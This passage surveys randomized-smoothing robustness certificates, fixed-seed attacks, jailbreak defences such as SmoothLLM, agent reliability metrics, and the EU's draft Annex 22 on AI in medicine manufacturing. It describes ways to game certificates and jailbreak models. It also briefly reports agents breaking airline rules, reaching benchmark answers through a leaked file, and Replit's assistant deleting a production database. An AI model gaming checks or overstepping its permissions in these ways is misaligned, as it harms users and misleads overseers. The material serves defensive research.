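Even if every copy gets the same class, the program cannot conclude that p is 1. The bound is then 0.001^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound again, at 99.9% confidence instead of 95%. It limits the radius that a given number of copies can support:

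| Noisy copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that is too large. A second run with new noise would typically change the count by about 30 votes and the radius by about half a percent, so the program, like the coin, is predictable without being repeatable.

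Cohen and colleagues' graphics card took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduced the number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image reaches a chosen radius, with the same statistical guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as locally linear and calculating part of the result instead of sampling it.

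Labelling an image without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An image near the threshold may get a label on one run and an abstention on the next.

### Results on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Later researchers put a diffusion model, a network used to generate pictures, in front of the classifier to remove most of the noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also trained the classifier on the cases where the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise were most harmful. Their system's certified accuracy, the share of images it both labels correctly and certifies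 at a given radius, is among the highest published for ImageNet.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of about five points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. At their highest noise level, σ = 1, an image could reach a radius of 3.0 only if at most three of the 10,000 copies got a different class. With more copies, they might have certified more images at that radius.

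More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses the noise level separately for each image. The guarantee would fail if a small change to the image could alter that choice, so the method also smooths and certifies the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise choice and the classification, and their chances of error add up. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

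### Fixing the seed of the noise

An engineer who wants both the guarantee and repeatable output might fix the seed, so that every image gets the same noise patterns. If the arithmetic also repeats, the program will return the same class and radius for a given image every time. Whether the 99.9% confidence still holds depends on who knew the seed and when they knew it.

The 99.9% applies to a classifier and an image chosen before the noise is drawn. At most 0.1% of the possible sets of noise would mislead the program about that image. Once the seed is public, an attacker can look for images where the noise it generates misleads the program.

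Suppose an altered photograph is within the certified radius, and the base classifier would label 60% of all its possible noisy copies "panda" and 40% "gibbon". The smoothed classifier's answer is "panda", but about 1.7% of random sets of 100 copies would give "gibbon" a majority. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can compute the vote for thousands of altered photographs and submit one that is labelled "gibbon". If the classifier abstains on close votes, this attack is much harder, because "gibbon" would then need about 67 of the 100 votes.

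In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested a fixed seed on small photographs from CIFAR-10. They agree that nobody can justify the certificate once an attacker knows the noise. But in practice, their attack did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise when the vote used at least five copies. This may be because similar images with the same noise get similar votes, so the attacker has fewer separate chances than the number of images suggests.

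That result does not hold for every defence. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Fixing the noise reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. A failed attack also does not prove that a defence is robust, because a better attack may succeed.

Fresh noise also lets an attacker resubmit the same image until a vote goes wrong, just as a user can keep asking a chatbot until it gives a rare harmful reply. Fixed noise prevents this. A server could instead compute each seed from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image gives the same result, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel by one level.

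A supplier who knows the seed in advance is a more serious problem than an outside attacker. In principle, the supplier could train a network to recognise the exact 100,000 noisy copies of a test image and output "panda" only for those copies. The program would then certify a radius of 1.91 for "panda", even if the true smoothed classifier returned another class.

Choosing the seed afterwards is no better, because smoothing certificates do not stay valid if a company picks a lucky noise seed. If it certifies an image with 1,000 noise seeds and reports the largest radius, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 certificates is false could be as high as 63%. Le and Cao's certificates, by contrast, stay valid even if the company picks a lucky training seed.

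An auditor can avoid these problems by drawing the seed after the supplier has handed over the classifier and someone else has chosen the test images. The auditor can then publish the seed so that anyone can replay the run. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) notes that the same set of noise samples can be used for all the images. Each certificate remains valid at its stated confidence, but one unlucky set could produce many false certificates at once.

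The noise must also have the distribution that the theorem assumes. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered one bit in every 64 inside a common pseudo-random generator. The change made the reported robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the change.

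Rounding can cause false certificates as well. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects the traces that rounding leaves when noise is added to a particular brightness. The standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although the class changed at a distance of 0.82. They fixed this by drawing the noisy brightness levels directly as whole numbers, which took almost no extra time when they reused the noise. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected method gave nearly the same results as the standard one.

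### Smoothing without randomness

For some kinds of change, a program can try every value of the noise instead of sampling it. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in an image.

The method cuts the brightness scale in two and replaces each number in the image with the midpoint of the part that contains it. It then moves the cut one level at a time and runs the classifier at every position. At some positions the cut is off the end of the scale, and the number becomes plain grey. Each number has its own offset, generated from a stored seed, but all the cuts move together.

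At the highest noise level Levine and Feizi tested, the cut has 3,091 possible positions. If an attacker changes one number by ten levels, the classifier's input changes in only the ten runs where the cut falls between the old value and the new one. Changes that add up to 1,254 levels across the whole image can therefore affect at most 1,254 runs. If "panda" won by 2,800 votes to 291, it would still have at least 1,546 votes, and any other class would have at most 1,545.

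This certificate has no sampling error, and the count works for any set of offsets. Knowing the seed does not help an attacker, because the proof does not assume the seed is random. At this noise level, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for the best earlier random method. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, which allows changes totalling 1,020 levels, certified accuracy rose from 27% to 36%.

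The same method does not work with ordinary added noise. If a program adds the same random number to two pixels, their difference stays the same, so a classifier that uses only the difference is not smoothed. Exact calculation is also possible for some simple classifiers, and *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) shows how to do it for certain decision trees.

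For Euclidean distance, the main alternative is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The usual bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, is far too loose for deep networks, but it becomes tight if every layer preserves distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A single run gives both the class and a radius, without noise or sampling error.

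Exact certificates still come with much lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network certified 22.4% of photographs at a radius of 1 and correctly labelled 41% of unaltered photographs. The corresponding figures for Hedayatnia and colleagues were 64% and 79%. For many uses, that gain in accuracy would justify a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

### Language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise is not defined for text, because text consists of separate tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the jailbreak, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it 98.8% of the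 time.

The 80% is hard to justify. SmoothLLM's formal certificate, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, but the defender may never have seen that jailbreak. Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption, because their theorem covers every change within the radius.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds. In its tests of two kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and uses data from known attacks to calculate the guarantee. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but a new type of jailbreak might not follow the same curve.

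Smoothing is easier to apply to models that accept pictures as well as text, because one can add noise to the picture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this, but notes that a certificate normally needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. Writing a long answer to each copy would take far too long, so the paper studies how the radius and accuracy depend on the number of copies.

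### Stable labels can still be wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so researchers can calculate it only on test images whose right answers they know. In use, a smoothing certificate can apply to a wrong label, just as a radius of m/L can.

Attackers can exploit this. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes how to alter an image so that most of its noisy copies get the same wrong class, which gives the wrong label a large certified radius. The altered image must lie outside any valid radius around the original, so the theorem still holds. But a user who trusted the label because its radius was large would be misled.

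The guarantee also covers only additive changes, meaning numbers added to the pixel values, up to a fixed total size (*Position*, 2025). Moving a camera slightly can shift every edge in a picture by a pixel. If that changes 1,000 pixels by 25 levels each, the new picture is a distance of about 3.1 from the old one. This is beyond the largest radius in the ImageNet results above, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

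## AI agents measured separately for consistency and predictability

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, unlike an image classifier, which gives a single label. The agent chooses an action, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, reads the result and chooses again. Each result becomes part of the input to the next step, so one early difference can lead two runs of the same task to different actions.

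In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well agents repeat their results and how well they judge those results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

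To measure consistency, the researchers planned to run every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any remaining variation would come from causes such as server load. Reasoning models do not let users set a temperature, so these models ran at their default settings.

The robustness score was accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user ("latest census pls"). Other tests made software tools fail at random, or altered date formats and the names of database fields.

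To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o check the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

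### Two agents that solve seven tasks in ten

Suppose agent A always solves the same seven of ten tasks and always fails the other three, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task on each run. Both have an average success rate of 70%, and most benchmarks report only that average.

Outcome consistency distinguishes them. If p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeed, the task scores

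(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p̂(1 − p̂), which is never more than 0.25. The formula equals 1 minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16.

B would get 0.16 only over a very large number of runs. In five runs, the split between successes and failures is often more lopsided than the true odds, so B's measured score would average about 0.33. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

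The predictability score is

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians call the average squared error the Brier score. If A and B both state 70% confidence on every task, the squared error is 0.09 on each success and 0.49 on each failure. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, so both agents score 0.79.

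| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.16 |
| Predictability if it always states 70% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Highest predictability it could expect | 1 | 0.79 |
| Share of tasks solved in all of five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |

Because Agent A is repeatable, it could raise its predictability to 1, but only by stating 100% confidence on the seven tasks it solves and 0% on the others. Agent B cannot expect to do better than 0.79, because its failures are random.

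B is the better agent if a program can check the answers, because it will nearly always produce a correct answer within a few attempts. A is easier to manage if it works unsupervised, because its owner can send the three tasks it fails to staff. But the owner can't tell from A's perfect consistency on ten tasks whether it will solve an eleventh.

Rabanser and colleagues also report two components of good confidence, calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, so an agent that states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident in the success. Ties count as half, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page. A and B both state 70% confidence on every task, so each gets a perfect 1 for calibration but only 0.5 for discrimination,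 which is no better than guessing.

### What the 15 models scored

The researchers publish their scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75. Over the 24 months in which the 15 models came out, accuracy rose steeply, but overall reliability rose only slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA.

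Two OpenAI models released four months apart illustrate the pattern. The GAIA scores in this table come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the others from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last row is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Measure | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
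| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Predictability (Brier-based) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability from always stating the average success rate | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least two fifths of the questions. Calibration improved on both benchmarks, while discrimination improved on τ-bench and fell on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, but its discrimination was only 0.57.

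The last row provides a check on the predictability scores. An owner could have matched the 0.84 scored by GPT-5.5's own ratings on τ-bench by measuring the model's average success rate there and assuming it for every task. GPT-5.2's ratings on τ-bench scored worse than this rule, and worse than stating 50% every time, which always scores 0.75. Its ratings on GAIA were more useful than their score of 0.78 indicates, because they ranked the tasks well and the owner could have kept the ranking and corrected the percentages.

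The τ-bench figures also come from very few runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the published scores fit three. An accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks), whereas no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) gives that percentage. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the gain in consistency is a difference of one task.

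An earlier version of the paper reported lower consistency because of an error in the formula, which gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a post about that version. Because of the error, those figures are the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. The team also discovered that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from public websites, and blocked those routes before the final tests.

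### Are small models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more.

Another explanation is that a weak model can fail very consistently. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, the lowest accuracy of all. Its outcome consistency was 0.84, which tied for the highest. On τ-bench, the scores in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* imply that it failed every run on at least 16 of the 26 tasks.

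This is partly because an agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 at Haiku's accuracy and 0.07 at GPT-5.5's. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency and the Brier-based predictability score both depend on it. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence will score 0.95 for predictability, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its failures from its successes.

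The researchers also compared the order of actions in successful runs only, so consistent failure could not raise the score. Haiku scored 0.55 on GAIA, near the bottom of a range from 0.53 to 0.79. At least for this model, high outcome consistency seems to come from failing the same questions each time.

Test conditions also complicate the comparison. Many of the newer models ran at default sampling settings, while the older ones mostly ran at temperature zero. On GAIA, agents browse live websites that can change between runs. On τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may word its replies differently each time. Some of the variation may therefore come from the test rather than the agent. A company using the agent would still have to deal with this variation, since real customers and websites vary too.

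### Robustness and safety

Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy on GAIA when tools failed at random. The other, GPT-5.2, kept 62%.

This test was milder than its fault rate suggests. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls, but in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, it then tries up to three times to recover. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of the faults reach the agent, which is about one call in 50. An agent could therefore do well on this test without being any good at handling errors.

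Rewording the instructions mattered more, as it did for single answers from chatbots. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77%, which would lower its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%. However, the rewordings were not always equivalent. In one published example, a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes a question about Paris, which removes a step of reasoning.

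Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of 78 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in five. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for all models. GPT-4o judged these cases, so the counts also depend on its reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that such measures could have given warning of well-known failures, such as when Replit's AI assistant deleted a customer's production database. They made this argument in hindsight and did not test the systems involved.

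### Would a more accurate agent need these measures?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents are still far from accurate enough for developers to work only on accuracy. They estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They accept that accuracy would eventually be enough, because an agent that never failed would score perfectly for consistency and could score perfectly for predictability by always stating 100% confidence.

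They also note that if overall reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last. The newest model in the final paper dates from May 2026, so the results don't show whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 follow the same trend.

### Confidence after the event

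"Predictability" has a narrow meaning in these tests because the agent gives its rating after it has finished, when it can see the full record of its actions. The rating can help someone decide whether to accept an answer to a GAIA question, but on τ-bench it may come too late to prevent a mistake such as refunding the wrong amount.

The rating also covers only success, so an agent could score 1 for predictability and still take actions that nobody expected. The airline cannot use the rating to predict whether the agent will check a customer's identity before opening an account, or how many times it will search the database.

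Measures of how similar an agent's actions are from run to run come closer to this. Agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for the sequence. This gap is partly built into the measures, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, while two runs with the same mix can differ in sequence. Resource use also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources on GAIA, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about half the average. But all these measures compare reruns of one task, so they do not show what the agent would do on a new one.

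Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because anyone can use it. The alternatives require access to the model's internal scores, a second model to judge each run, or past tasks with known results to train a separate predictor.

### Forecasts from outside the model

*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for assessors, which are separate predictors that estimate a model's chance of success on a question before the model sees it. It provides leading language models' results on individual questions, along with some simple assessors. It scores each model and assessor as a pair, so developers can improve the result with a better assessor or with a model whose failures are easier to predict. The same framework could cover agents.

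Suppose the three tasks that agent A always fails all involve travel vouchers. An assessor trained on A's record might learn to predict failure whenever a customer mentions a voucher, which would help it forecast the result of the eleventh task. But if those three tasks also had the longest conversations, the assessor could learn the wrong feature, as the hospital's X-ray model did with portable scanners. *PredictaBoard* therefore tests assessors on unfamiliar kinds of questions as well as familiar ones.

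Unrepeatable behaviour limits how accurate any forecast can be. Agent B fails at random, so even a perfect assessor would mispredict 30% of its runs. The τ-bench results allow a rough estimate for GPT-5.5. On each of five tasks, one of its three runs ended differently from the other two, so an assessor that knew the usual outcome of every task would still have mispredicted 5 of the 78 runs, or 6%. An assessor that always predicted success would have mispredicted 16, or 21%.

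About a third of those 16 errors therefore came from runs that did not repeat. The other 11 came from not knowing which tasks the agent could do, and all of them could remain even if the agent were perfectly repeatable. On GAIA, the published consistency score implies that prediction errors are unavoidable on roughly 12% to 17% of runs, while someone who always predicted success would be wrong on 37%. The unavoidable share may be higher than these estimates, because an unreliable task can easily give the same result a few times in a row, just as an unstable prompt could in Suzuki's test.

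### Making an agent take the same steps

Developers can also restrict what an agent can do. Dhage's *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls its access to tools. The harness divided each task into four fixed stages: load the data, validate it, do the main work and write a report. It allowed exactly one tool at each stage, checked the tool's output, and stopped the run after a limited number of failed attempts.

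Dhage used two made-up tasks with known answers. One was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other to classify ten clauses of a contract. Two open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times under each set of conditions. The table shows how many runs exactly matched the most common record of plan, tools, stages and output.

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | Harness with fixed plan format | Correct results with fixed plan format |
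|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

The first harness made repeatability significantly worse on the contract task for both models. Dhage traced this to the plan each model wrote before starting. Tools, stages and outputs were already almost the same on every successful run, with or without the harness, but the plan might contain "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. One such difference was enough to prevent a match.

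Dhage then required the plan to follow a fixed format and made the harness reject any plan that did not list the permitted stages and tools. Three of the four combinations now matched on every run. In the fourth, Qwen failed to call a required tool in two runs.

Much of this improvement comes from how the harness records plans, not from a change in the agent's behaviour. After accepting a plan, the harness logs a standard version of it instead of the model's own text, so differences in wording no longer appear in the log. The agent's actions hardly varied even before the harness did this.

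The fixed plan format used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than running without a harness. It made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower, probably because Gemma had to rewrite more of its plans.

Dhage reports correctness separately, because "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible". For example, when Gemma did the loan calculations without the harness, only 42% of the records matched, but at least 97% of the results were correct. If the developer gave the calculating tool the wrong loss rate, all 100 runs could match exactly and report the same wrong total.

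The harness provides a kind of predictability that a seed cannot. Anyone who reads its code can predict that the agent will use these four tools in this order or stop, whatever the input or the model's output. A developer could verify this property as they would ordinary software. It does not cover the values the model passes to each tool. In an earlier study by Yagubyan, which Dhage cites, agents were much more consistent in tool order (average score about 0.87) than in those values (about 0.69).

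A developer can fix the sequence of steps only when they know the right steps beforehand. Dhage did not test tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just found, as it does in most GAIA questions. A harness that fixed the steps in such tasks would remove the main reason for using an agent.

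## Rules that ask for identical outputs

Dhage chose to make an agent's runs match, but European medicines regulators have proposed to require identical outputs from any trained model that helps make important decisions in a medicine factory. The proposal, published in July 2025, is a new annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making and testing medicines. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates.

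PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Checking filled vials for defects is probably one example. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the drug industry's international federation, notes that some countries require manufacturers to inspect every vial. Manual inspection is slow and older software rejects many good vials, so companies have turned to image classifiers.

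### What the draft admits

Under the draft, a model for critical use must be static, meaning that its parameters do not change after release. It must also be deterministic. The draft covers only "models with a deterministic output which, when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs", and companies should not use a model for critical purposes if it "might not provide identical outputs".

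The next paragraph begins "Following the above" and excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Companies may still use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. Neither the draft nor the European Commission's web page inviting comments, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, explains why identical outputs should be required.

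The definition is close to repeatability as used here, but it leaves out the configuration. Suzuki's pipeline gave identical outputs across repeated runs on the same type of GPU, but 34 labels differed between the two types tested. An inspector would probably accept such a system on either type, because another part of the draft requires companies to control the configuration and assess any change to it.

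Identical inputs are also rare in a factory. If a vial passes the camera twice, small differences in its position and the lighting produce two different image files. A repeatable classifier could accept a vial with a faint crack on the first pass and reject it on the second, and still satisfy the definition.

Requiring identical outputs excludes some models that come with guarantees. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier draws fresh noise for each image, so it might not give identical outputs, although their theorem limits how its answer can change. The ordinary classifier that labelled a panda "gibbon" would meet the requirement. A company could make the smoothed classifier eligible by fixing the noise seed, but it would then have to show that nobody had exploited knowledge of that seed.

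### The draft's other requirements

Most of the draft is about other things, and these bear much more directly on how a model will treat new inputs.

| Requirement | What the company must do | Bearing on predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Describe the task and the full range of inputs, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups where relevant | Defines the inputs that a prediction has to cover |
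| Acceptance criteria | Set pass marks before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | Sets the limits that the model should stay within |
| Test data | Use enough correctly labelled examples from every subgroup, and keep them separate from the training data | Provides evidence about inputs the model has not seen |
| Explanation | Record and review the features that contributed to decisions during testing | May expose a model that relies on the wrong feature |
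| Confidence | Log the model's confidence and consider marking doubtful cases "undecided" | Helps to predict which outputs will be wrong |
| Operation | Control changes, and monitor the model's performance and its inputs | Shows when the test results may no longer apply |
| Human review | Keep records of staff reviews if the company has tested the model less, and possibly check every output | Can catch errors, but does not predict them |

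The test set must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" in each subgroup as well as overall. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its classifier misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials. By the zero-failure bound, it must test the classifier on photographs of 299 different cracked vials, with no misses. For the same confidence about chipped rims, loose stoppers and floating particles, it needs 299 examples of each.

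The rule that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces requires a measured baseline. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. The missing baseline will be as much a problem for image classifiers as for language models.

A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why the range of inputs matters. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a company that used an AI tool to grade the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company then used it at a packaging site. It graded deviations there low or medium when it did not find familiar words such as "sterile", although some should have been high.

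Staff approved all of these grades because each looked reasonable by itself. Bhandari's team saw the pattern only when it compared several months of results by site. Making the tool repeatable would not have helped. Testing each site as a subgroup might have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the tool, and monitoring the inputs might have exposed it soon afterwards. The company now requires a formal assessment before it uses the tool at a new site.

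The draft requires identical outputs, but its section on explanation suggests SHAP and LIME, two methods of estimating which features of an input mattered most. Common versions of both use random samples. KernelSHAP is one of these, and its top reasons changed with the seed in Zhou and colleagues' test. A model could therefore satisfy the definition while the explanation that an inspector reviews varies from run to run.

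### The case for requiring repeatability

Repeatability makes a model easier to investigate. Suppose a hospital finds a cracked vial that the factory's classifier had accepted. If the factory kept the photograph and the configuration, an investigator can rerun the classifier, confirm that the model made the error, and alter parts of the image to find out why. With an unrepeatable model, the investigator might get "reject" on the rerun and be unable to tell whether the model, the camera or the record was at fault.

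Suppose the company updates its software and runs 500 stored photographs through the old and new versions. If two runs of the old version disagree on 5% of photographs, about 25 labels would change even without an update, and staff could not tell which labels the update had changed. With a repeatable classifier, every changed label would come from the update, and staff could examine each one, as Suzuki did after changing the GPU.

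These are good reasons to prefer a repeatable model when two models are otherwise equally good, but weaker reasons to exclude all unrepeatable models. A company could store an unrepeatable model's outputs and measure how much they vary. This takes more work but may be worthwhile if the model makes fewer errors.

A repeat test is also easy to administer. An inspector can send the same file twice and compare the results in minutes, whereas judging whether a test set covers all the rare variations takes expertise and time. But a company could easily pass the repeat test with a random model by storing the model's first answer to each input and returning it whenever the same input came back. The first answer to each new input would still be as random as before.

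### Objections and the 2026 workshop

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Companies at that meeting asked for more flexibility, including the option to use language models in critical applications under a strong risk-based framework. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that a main theme of the comments was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies outright.

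IFPMA calls the draft's wording prescriptive and restrictive. It adds that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. The federation represents companies that would have to comply, so its preference for flexibility is unsurprising. Its more specific objection is that GMP usually assumes "locked" algorithms and so has no established way to handle models that keep learning. It suggests that companies could agree performance criteria for updates to these models with regulators in advance.

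Drapeau argues that drug makers already control processes that vary. A potency assay that uses living cells gives somewhat different results each time, and laboratories manage this with acceptance limits and monitoring. Staff are even less consistent, so companies train them and check their work. US rules on electronic records, which Suzuki quotes, require "consistent intended performance", and a process can meet that standard without producing identical results.

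The comparison with assays is a fair argument against requiring identical outputs, but it is less reassuring about language models. A laboratory can repeat an assay and average out much of the random error. Averaging several replies from a model would also reduce random variation, but it would not correct a model that consistently misreads one kind of report. Drapeau accepts that random output is only part of the difficulty and that reviewers may miss an error stated confidently.

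EMA responded with a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The event's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, describes an open session for experts followed by a closed review by the group drafting the annex. The agency asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how reliably guardrails could catch invented data. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

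EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The workshop was therefore a good way to learn what companies could do, but probably a less reliable guide to what regulators should permit.

Bioprocess Online interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, before the workshop for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said the drafters would decide whether to move from asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic to considering how it affects patients and products and how companies could reduce the risks.

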